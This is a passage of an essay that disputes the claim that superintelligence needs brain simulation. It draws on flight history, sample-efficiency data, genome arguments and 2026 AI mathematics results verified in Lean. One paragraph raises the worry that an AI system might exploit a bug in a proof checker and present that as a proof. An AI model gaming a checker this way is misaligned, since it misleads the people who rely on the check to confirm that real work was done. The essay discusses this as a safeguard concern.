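To illustrate the argument, Kokotajlo imagines a debate about flying machines in the late 1800s. An optimist called Shorty says that people will fly within a few years of building engines as powerful for their weight as a bird's muscles. Longs, a sceptic, answers that nobody knows how birds soar without flapping or steer without crashing. Longs adds that struts and motors leave out the flow of air between feathers, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce a bird. Modern sceptics make similar points about neural networks. Longs was right that people understood little about birds, but this did not delay the aeroplane as Longs expected.

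Kokotajlo says he guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the decisive factor before he had any data. A research assistant then collected figures for historical engines. They showed that the ratio improved over time and that powered flight arrived at about the point where engines matched bird muscle. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine produced about 12 horsepower and weighed about 80 kilograms, giving it a ratio of roughly 110 watts per kilogram. Many engines are missing from the data, most of the steam figures include the weight of the whole locomotive, and the figure for bird muscle comes from one species.

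Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not in which decade. Samuel Langley, the Wrights' better-funded rival, had an engine that produced nearly four times as much power per kilogram as theirs, yet his aircraft crashed into the Potomac nine days before they flew. The closeness of the two attempts fits Kokotajlo's claim, but Langley's failure shows that a powerful engine could not make up for a bad design.

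Kokotajlo wrote that with engines a hundred times better, people could have flown in a very simple craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity. He later acknowledged that a low centre of gravity would not keep such a craft stable. He said the mistake had made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights.

Shorty's equivalent of engine power for AI is a network as large as a human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime. It is unclear whether engineers have reached this point. On Carlsmith's figures, training GPT-4 had used more computation by 2023 than a brain does in 32 years. But if one weight corresponds to one synapse, the largest networks are still smaller than a brain. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, and describes the precedent of flight as weak evidence about when AI will arrive.

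### How far thinking resembles flying

Anyone can see whether a machine is flying, and the same physics applies to animals and aircraft. *Planes II*, a chapter by the physicist David MacKay, asks how far an Arctic tern, a godwit and a Boeing 747 can fly, and treats the three as examples of one problem. The lift on any of their wings is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\, v^2 S\, C_L,$$

where ρ is the density of the air, *v* the speed, *S* the area of the wing and *C_L* a number that depends mainly on its shape and angle. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the wing has feathers. Intelligence has no comparable formula, so nobody can say with the same confidence which features of the brain an engineer can leave out. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* calls Bostrom's neglect of the nature of intelligence the biggest problem with his argument.

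The Wright brothers built their aeroplane without a complete theory of flight. Mathematicians were still working out why wings produce lift, and the brothers relied on measurements from their own wind tunnel. Similarly, people can recognise a superintelligence without agreeing on a theory of intelligence. Those who disagree about whether a test is fair can still agree on whether a machine has cured a disease.

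The Wrights also studied birds, and steered by twisting their aircraft's wings, much as birds do. Engineers still borrow from birds today. Airbus' *The albatross is inspiring tomorrow's aircraft wings* (2019) describes a small remote-controlled aircraft whose hinged wing-tips, up to a third of the wing's length, can flap freely in flight. These examples are a reason not to ignore the brain, but they do not support the necessity premise. The Wrights took an idea about steering from birds and left out the feathers, muscles and flapping. Their approach is closer to that of Bostrom's programmers who borrow principles than to whole brain emulation.

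A more serious worry is that flight is only one example, and perhaps an unusually favourable one. Flight may be an easier problem than human-level intelligence, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved it separately, while human-level intelligence has evolved only once on Earth, as far as anyone knows.

Engineers still trail nature badly at some tasks. A bacterium can copy itself from simple nutrients in about 20 minutes, and no machine can do anything like it. Nuclear fusion is a weaker example. Physicists worked out in the 1930s how stars shine, and no power station runs on fusion, but engineers are attempting something harder than copying a star. A cubic metre of the Sun's core produces only about 280 watts, so a perfect copy of it would be useless as a power station.

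Engineers trail nature in some aspects of flight. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* compares flyers by the mass they move multiplied by the distance they move it, per joule of energy. An albatross achieves 1.4 to 3.0 kilogram-metres per joule and a Boeing 747-400 only 0.39 to 0.83. In an updated table from AI Impacts (2020), the best estimate for the Wright Flyer is 0.042, about a fiftieth of the albatross's. The same table gives 111.7 for a solar-powered aircraft, the Zephyr S, but that is hard to believe, because in still air it would need over 1,000 times as much lift as drag, and the best gliders manage about 70. The Wright Flyer flew despite its inefficiency, and the 747 can carry hundreds of people, far more weight than an albatross can lift.

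The debate lacks a representative sample of cases. AI Impacts began one in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, but its page says the project is unfinished and has no results. Flight shows that engineers can sometimes do without nature's complexity, but how often they can will remain unclear until someone completes such a study.

### A test for sceptics: learning from little data

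Kokotajlo thinks an appeal to the brain can have merit, but a sceptic who points to some property of the brain must show that AI needs it and that engineers won't achieve it soon after they have large enough networks and long enough training. This test is for arguments about when AI will arrive. Someone who claims that superintelligence is impossible must show that engineers will never achieve the property or a substitute for it.

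His main example is learning from little data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) estimates that a 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, whereas the largest language models train on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), at least 100,000 times as much.

The fact that people learn from less data is not enough to pass the test. A bird that used energy as wastefully as an aeroplane would soon die, but aeroplanes are still useful. Kokotajlo therefore sketched a better argument. Running a company or leading an army offers few examples to learn from, and a slow learner would make serious mistakes while the world changed. Decades of research have not produced machines that learn from as little data as people do. Larger networks need less data, but on current trends they would still need more than people, and searching for a better design as evolution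 did would take too much computation. He called this a good argument but was not convinced. He suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that flying machines would need a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air, yet the efficiency proved unnecessary and the control was not very difficult to achieve.

A superintelligence would need to do well where data are scarce, for example with a disease that only a dozen people have ever had. But it might not need to learn as people do. If a thousand copies of a program each worked for a year and shared what they learned, every copy could draw on a thousand years of experience.

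The claim that decades of research have failed is also weaker than it sounds. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, notes that many standard tests let researchers generate practice data easily, so better scores may not mean that programs are learning from less. The Atari 100k test limits a program's practice to 400,000 frames of each video game, which is just under two hours of play at 60 frames a second. Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), reached superhuman performance within this limit, partly by using larger networks.

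A later program, EfficientZero V2, learns a model of each game and uses it to plan. Its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline, though it did badly on some games where rewards are rare and a player must explore for a long time. People have an advantage in such games because they already know what keys and ladders are for. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple game, and people took over 20 minutes to finish it instead of under 2.

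"Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap" argues that such prior knowledge explains much of the difference between people and machines, and that the brain's size may explain some of the rest. The second suggestion can be checked roughly with a formula that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

*L* is the model's error in predicting text, *N* its number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters are constants. When developers divide their computing power well between size and data, the last two terms are about equal. An infinitely large network would reduce the term with *N* to zero, so it could reach the same error with the data term twice as large. With β at about 0.37, a corrected estimate, the saving in data is a factor of

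$$2^{1/0.37} \approx 6.5.$$

The saving is greater for a small model trained on an unusually large amount of text, but it is still far below 100,000. Nobody knows whether the formula applies to anything like a brain, but if it does, size alone explains little of the gap.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks prior experience does not explain the gap either. In a comment on the same post, he argues that no existing general-purpose program could spend 18 years watching videos, reading and exploring virtual worlds, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. He also observes that people born blind are about as intelligent as everyone else, even though he estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching a sighted person's brain is visual. The amount of sensory data therefore can't be the main reason humans learn so well.

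Byrnes makes a good case that machines lack something important, but he thinks researchers could find it. He guesses that a human-level AI could learn and run on a single graphics processor made for video games. The gap between people and machines gives sceptics a serious argument that superintelligence will take longer to arrive. To show that it is impossible, they would need a reason why no program could ever close the gap, and progress on Atari games, though the games are simple, suggests otherwise.

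### What fits in a genome

Kurzweil's estimate of the genome's design information depends on how far someone can compress it. A simpler calculation gives an upper limit. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

$$3.1 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bits} = 6.2 \times 10^9\ \text{bits} = 775\ \text{million bytes}.$$

A list of every synapse's target would be roughly 580,000 times as long as the genome. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and guesses about the size of that part vary widely. Mind Matters' *A Neuroscientist on Why We Can Build Human-like Brains* reports a figure of 25 million bytes from the neuroscientist Manuel Brenner, while a comment on *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* puts it at about one million. Even if the whole genome were devoted to the brain, nearly all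 the detail in the list would have to come from growth and learning.

Much of the detail in a brain's wiring may be unimportant, since even worms of the same age and sex are wired quite differently. The rest matters to the person who has it, but engineers could let a machine develop its own through experience, as Turing suggested with his child machine. Similarly, the program that trains a large model is tiny compared with the weights it produces.

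Biologists object that a genome specifies nothing by itself. PZ Myers made this reply to Kurzweil in 2010, arguing that the real program is the development of the whole organism. A fertilised egg already contains the machinery that reads DNA. Each new cell develops according to its neighbours and chemical signals, and its proteins fold according to the laws of physics. Counting the bytes in a genome therefore leaves out what is needed to carry out its instructions.

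Information theory gives a way to state the objection. Let *K* be the length of the shortest set of instructions for producing a brain. The length depends on what reads the instructions, but

$$K_{\text{computer}} \leq K_{\text{cell}} + c,$$

where *c* is the length of a program that makes a computer treat DNA as a cell would. The genome puts a limit on the first term on the right, if the cell counts as the reader. Nobody knows how large *c* is, because it includes all the relevant chemistry of an egg and its surroundings. The inequality also gives no indication of how long the instructions would take to run. Simulating nine months of embryonic chemistry, molecule by molecule, would be hopeless.

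Myers's objection refutes the claim that the brain's design is only 775 million bytes long. It weakens the point about learning less, because the egg, like the genome, does not contain a wiring diagram of the adult brain. Mind Matters also fairly criticises Brenner for assuming, rather than proving, that the brain is basically a machine for recognising patterns. A short recipe does not show what kind of machine it makes, and engineers still have to find a recipe that works on computers.

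### Copying what a circuit does

Byrnes thinks engineers can build AGI without first explaining the brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he accepts much of what sceptics believe about biology. He doubts that scientists will fully explain even the simplest worm's nervous system in the foreseeable future, because evolution can use any physical property of a cell, however odd.

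In one of his examples, a 1996 experiment, Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit of 37 logic gates on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit did a job that seemed impossible with so few parts. It used stray electrical effects as well as the gates' normal switching, and it behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Another example is a group of about thirty neurons that generates rhythms in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters. Biologists have its wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain how it works, even though a programmer can produce a rhythm with a single line of code.

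Byrnes argues more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can work out what it does and why that helps, then write ordinary code that does the same. He expects the main principles of human intelligence to be easier to understand than a microscopic worm, because engineers know which human abilities they want, such as conversation and invention, whereas any detail of a worm's neurons might be an accident or an adaptation to some rare emergency. On the podcast Brain Inspired, he said that understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI and understanding it completely are "different questions".

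He is most confident about the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. He is much less confident about the brainstem and hypothalamus, where he thinks many instincts have no tidy explanation. He believes researchers already vaguely understand the neocortex, but he calls this belief a "not-terribly-justified gut feeling" and acknowledges that many neuroscientists know more than he does and disagree.

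The stomach rhythm is also an unusually convenient example, because anyone who can describe a rhythm can program one. By contrast, programmers knew for decades what a face-recognition program had to do, but the ones they wrote by hand worked poorly. They eventually got good results by training neural networks on large collections of photographs.

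## What AI systems achieve without simulating a brain

Engineers have since trained neural networks to do much harder tasks than recognising faces. If those networks do not simulate brains, their abilities are direct evidence against the necessity premise.

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which learn mainly from text. Such a model reads text as a sequence of tokens and calculates how likely each possible token is to come next. In the first stage of training, a program adjusts the weights to reduce

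$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would score 0, and one that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. Developers usually train the model further, for example by rewarding correct answers. When people use it, it writes one token at a time and reads each one back before choosing the next, normally with its weights unchanged.

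Nothing in this process represents a spike, a dendrite or a chemical messenger. Backpropagation, the method for working out which weights to change, did not come directly from neuroscience, as Quanta Magazine points out. Some other ideas did, though, including the layered design of image-recognition networks, which came from David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's discoveries about vision in cats. The neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and her team have found that artificial networks and human brains process sentences in some similar ways. But a partial resemblance that appears after training does not make a network a model of the brain.

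Language models model what people write, not the brain processes behind it. A sceptic might answer that they still simulate human minds, because they imitate the people who wrote the text. Defining "simulation" that broadly would preserve the necessity premise but undermine the simulation premise, because engineers built these models without having to deal with the brain's complexity.

### A conjecture about two formulas

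On 23 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released an AI-written proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in the late 1970s. Its rival OpenAI released another proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that both come with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

The conjecture concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with *a* and *b* in its first row and *c* and *d* in its second, they are

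$$\text{determinant} = ad - bc, \qquad \text{permanent} = ad + bc.$$

For a larger table, both formulas multiply together one number from each row and column, do this for every possible choice of numbers, and combine the products. The only difference is that the permanent adds all the products, while the determinant subtracts half of them. The minus signs make a shortcut possible, so a computer can find the determinant of a table with 100 rows in under a million steps of arithmetic. The best known methods for the permanent need about 2^100 steps, or roughly 10^30.

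Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut using only additions and multiplications. Theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains formulas that are easy in this sense, such as the determinant, and VNP is a larger class that contains the permanent. Anthropic's proof shows that for large tables with *n* rows, the number of steps must be at least

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

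for some positive constant *c*. Any fixed power of *n*, such as *n*^5, equals 2 raised to a multiple of log *n*, so this expression eventually overtakes it. OpenAI's proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), calls this the most important result in his field so far this year. He writes that mathematicians had hoped to separate the permanent from the determinant with a research programme based on algebraic geometry. The proof by Anthropic's model uses almost none of that programme, which was the best-known human plan. It splits the problem into two cases and settles one of them by diagonalization, the kind of argument Turing used for the halting problem.

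### The Riemann hypothesis

Three days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he found with the company's model Claude. This was the most famous open problem in mathematics and dates from 1859. In the version that is easiest to understand, it limits how far the number of primes up to *x*, written π(*x*), can stray from a simple estimate. In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that if the hypothesis is true, then for all but small *x*

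$$\left|\pi(x) - \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}\right| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}.$$

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The estimate is about 38,000 too high, which is within the 1.1 million error the formula allows. Mathematicians had checked many such cases, but only a proof could cover all of them.

The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function, meaning inputs at which it equals zero, all lie on one line. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove this, but had raised the proven minimum share of these zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October, an AI system had proved that none of these zeros lies more than 3/8 from the line. Human experts worked through that proof and understood it, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

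Nobody yet understands the full proof in this way. Alpöge released it as about 17 million lines of Lean code. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), he explained that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Mathematicians can still be confident that the proof is correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the real hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independently written programs accept the proof.

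One worry was that an AI system might exploit a bug in the checking software instead of proving the theorem. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, had just written a checker called con-leche to deal with this. It comes with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless told to. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) adds that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, although several without one did not hold up.

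### How much the mathematicians contributed

Claude had human help with the Riemann proof. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a statement in which Alpöge says he chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting. He says he steered Claude to a similar situation in the real problem, and that from there Claude "far outpaced me". He was astonished, for example, by Claude's choice of how many times to repeat a certain construction. Torres describes months of expert guidance.

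In other cases people did much less. According to Torres, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. Aaronson describes a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song on finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as towns joined by cable. Decades ago, theorists came very close to a method that never relies on chance and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Khanna and colleagues write that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated all the main ideas for such a method, and that they themselves checked and simplified the result.

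These results refute the idea that original mathematical reasoning requires a simulated brain. To maintain that superintelligence requires one, a sceptic must either say which other abilities do or deny that the AI systems can really do what their results suggest.

### Contaminated tests

In October 2026, a few weeks before the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, Landgrebe and Smith argued that much of the evidence for AI's abilities comes from tests that no longer measure what they were meant to measure.

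Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real faults and requests from open-source software projects. A model must change the code so that it passes the project's own tests. Leading models scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores. It had examined 138 problems that a strong model repeatedly failed, and found serious flaws in 82 of them. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, which strongly suggests contamination, meaning that the solutions were in the training data.

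The two faults have opposite effects on scores. Memorising a solution inflates a model's score, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct answers, which lowers it. Landgrebe and Smith say the benchmark overstated the models' ability, but the audit alone doesn't establish that. SWE-bench Pro, a newer test designed to limit contamination, supports their claim better. Leading models scored about 23% on it at its release, although, as Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge, its tasks are also longer and harder.

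Multiple-choice exams have the same weakness. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment by Chunyuan Deng and colleagues, who hid one wrong option in each question and found that some commercial models could fill it in. Knowing the subject wouldn't help a student guess which wrong answers the examiner had invented, so these models had probably seen the questions.

Landgrebe and Smith explain such failures with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. This can happen without cheating on individual questions. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models, some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company enters 20 equally good versions, and chance moves each one's score up or down by about 10 points. The highest score will on average be about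 19 points above the versions' true score.

### Problems with no answers to memorise

Landgrebe and Smith predict that machines will fail constantly renewed tests because they cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

Taken literally, this is already false, since almost every long paragraph that a user types is a new sequence, and models routinely respond sensibly to such paragraphs. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean new kinds of problem. Their evidence is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Parshin Shojaee and colleagues found that the models of that time failed completely on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles were large enough. But the Tower of Hanoi is a well-known puzzle. Moving a stack of *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, so 15 discs need 32,767 moves. A model can fail by losing its place in such a long list, which is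 a real weakness but has little to do with whether the kind of problem is new.

Open problems are a better test of the prediction. Developers could not have trained a model on a published proof of VP ≠ VNP, because there wasn't one. Unpublished work is harder to exclude. When OpenAI announced in September that its model had solved a famous problem about the flow of fluids, rumours about where the proof came from were already circulating among mathematicians, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. OpenAI denied all the allegations. Alessandro Masullo had also been showing other mathematicians a draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis for months. But Mowshowitz describes his approach as different, and the draft still has gaps, so copying it would not have produced a proof that passes Lean's checks.

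The training data did contain the earlier work that the Riemann proof builds on. Torres reports that one number theorist told Quanta Magazine the proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Human mathematicians also build on what they have read, and nobody concludes from this that they memorised their theorems.

The data also contained expert opinion, which AI systems have sometimes proved wrong. This autumn Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems must take to solve. A program that could only repeat what experts had written would not have done this. Aaronson says the refutation lowered his confidence that P and NP are different from 97% to 95%, and that the proof of VP ≠ VNP then raised it to 96%.

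Goodhart's law also largely doesn't apply to proof checkers. A company can improve its Chatbot Arena score without improving its model, because users don't always prefer true answers. But if a proof checker is sound and is given the right statement, a model can satisfy it only by producing a valid proof. Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone can design a test of reliability under changing conditions that developers can't learn to game, but Lean comes very close to being one for mathematics.

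Their best reply is that mathematics suits machines unusually well. Its rules never change, and it lacks the shifting surroundings that they argue make human behaviour impossible to model. They could accept all these proofs and still say that machines will fail in an open world. But they would have to give up the prediction in its general form, since machines can solve some problems whose solutions nobody has written down.

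### Unfamiliar games and paid work

Two other tests come closer to everyday conditions. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what the controls do and how to win, and scores higher for using fewer moves. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all the games while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra also reached 100% with software that engineers had adapted for OpenAI's models.

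The official games are not public, so models can't have memorised their solutions. But developers may have trained their models on similar games, and the difference between 70.3% and 100% shows how much the surrounding software matters. Even so, the games are the kind of test Landgrebe and Smith asked for, and models went from almost total failure to a high score in eight months.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid projects that freelancers have already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Claude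 Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two slightly older models.

This result is harder to dismiss than an exam score, because a client's brief rarely has one correct answer that a model could have memorised. Sceptics can still point out that the best model did worse than the professional on almost three projects in five.

### Could a machine rival a crow?

Smith said in 2022 that no machine could match even a crow. Machines can prove theorems, but crows are good at things that are difficult for machines. In 2018 Auguste von Bayern and colleagues reported an experiment in which New Caledonian crows could see food in a box but had only rods that were too short to reach it. Four of the eight birds fitted rods together to make a longer tool without being shown how. Crows also fly, find their own food, recognise danger and raise young.

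Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines will never acquire such skills because no suitable training data could ever exist. They say that much of what people and animals do depends on practical intelligence, which people can't write down because it works below the level of consciousness.

A machine can also learn by practising. In 2023 Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a racing drone that learned to fly mainly by trial and error in a simulator. It won 15 of its 25 races against three human champions, who did not have to explain to it how to take a corner. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they made many mistakes.

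The drone Swift can do only one thing, and a tidying robot is much slower and clumsier than a person. No robot comes close to a crow's full range of abilities, so Smith's claim is still true of existing machines. As a claim about all future machines, it depends on the argument about training data, and Swift is a counterexample to that argument.

A superintelligence has to outperform people only at intellectual tasks, so it would not necessarily have to outdo a crow at the things crows do. But some intellectual work depends on a feel for physical things. An engineer who has never handled a tool may design parts that nobody can assemble, and a machine might have the same trouble.

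### What the machines still lack

Sceptics can also point out that language models derive almost all their abilities from human writing. A model trained without any of it could not define a prime number. Matthew Cobb, a historian of science, told Quanta Magazine that such systems "do not understand anything" and that even a maggot knows things about the world in a way no computer does.

Dependence on human examples may limit what machines can achieve, but they can sometimes learn without such examples. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaZero was given only the rules of chess and Go, learned both games by playing against itself, and beat the strongest existing programs. Cobb may be right about understanding, but the definition of superintelligence does not require it.

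Models' frozen weights are a more practical problem. An employee who has spent a year in a job knows a great deal that nobody wrote down, whereas a model has to rely on notes. A model can do a lot with notes. The 17 million lines of the Riemann proof are far more than current models can take in at once, so Claude must have relied on results stored in files. But a stored theorem is more dependable than notes about a difficult customer, because it stays true and its meaning is exact.

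Landgrebe and Smith say that AI-generated code contains many errors and often ignores the design of the larger system, which raises maintenance costs and sometimes causes breakdowns. They cite outages at Amazon in March 2026. They also concede that language models are very effective for programming if people review the output carefully. The models are therefore useful tools, but if their code always needs careful review, they do not outperform the best human programmers.

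The pattern of successes matters as well. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, suggests that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and programming. The world might then have machines that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Mowshowitz gives an example of such unevenness. Someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was within 40 days, and it answered 0.05%, adding that any forecast above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. (People did poorly too. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof in about 2035.)

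Proving theorems does not by itself make an AI system superintelligent, because superintelligence covers nearly all intellectual tasks. AI systems also have limits within mathematics. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity that settling whether P equals NP remains far out of reach for both people and machines, although Aaronson thinks a proof could come at any time.

One likely reason for the unevenness is that computers can check some kinds of work quickly. A model can attempt a proof or a program millions of times, and software can immediately identify which attempts succeeded. Nobody can do this for a company's ten-year strategy or a peace treaty, because the results take a long time to appear and people may still disagree about them. Developers may or may not find a way to train good judgement without such automatic checks. But human brains lack them too, and no sceptic has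 yet explained why simulating a brain would be the only way to develop good judgement without them.
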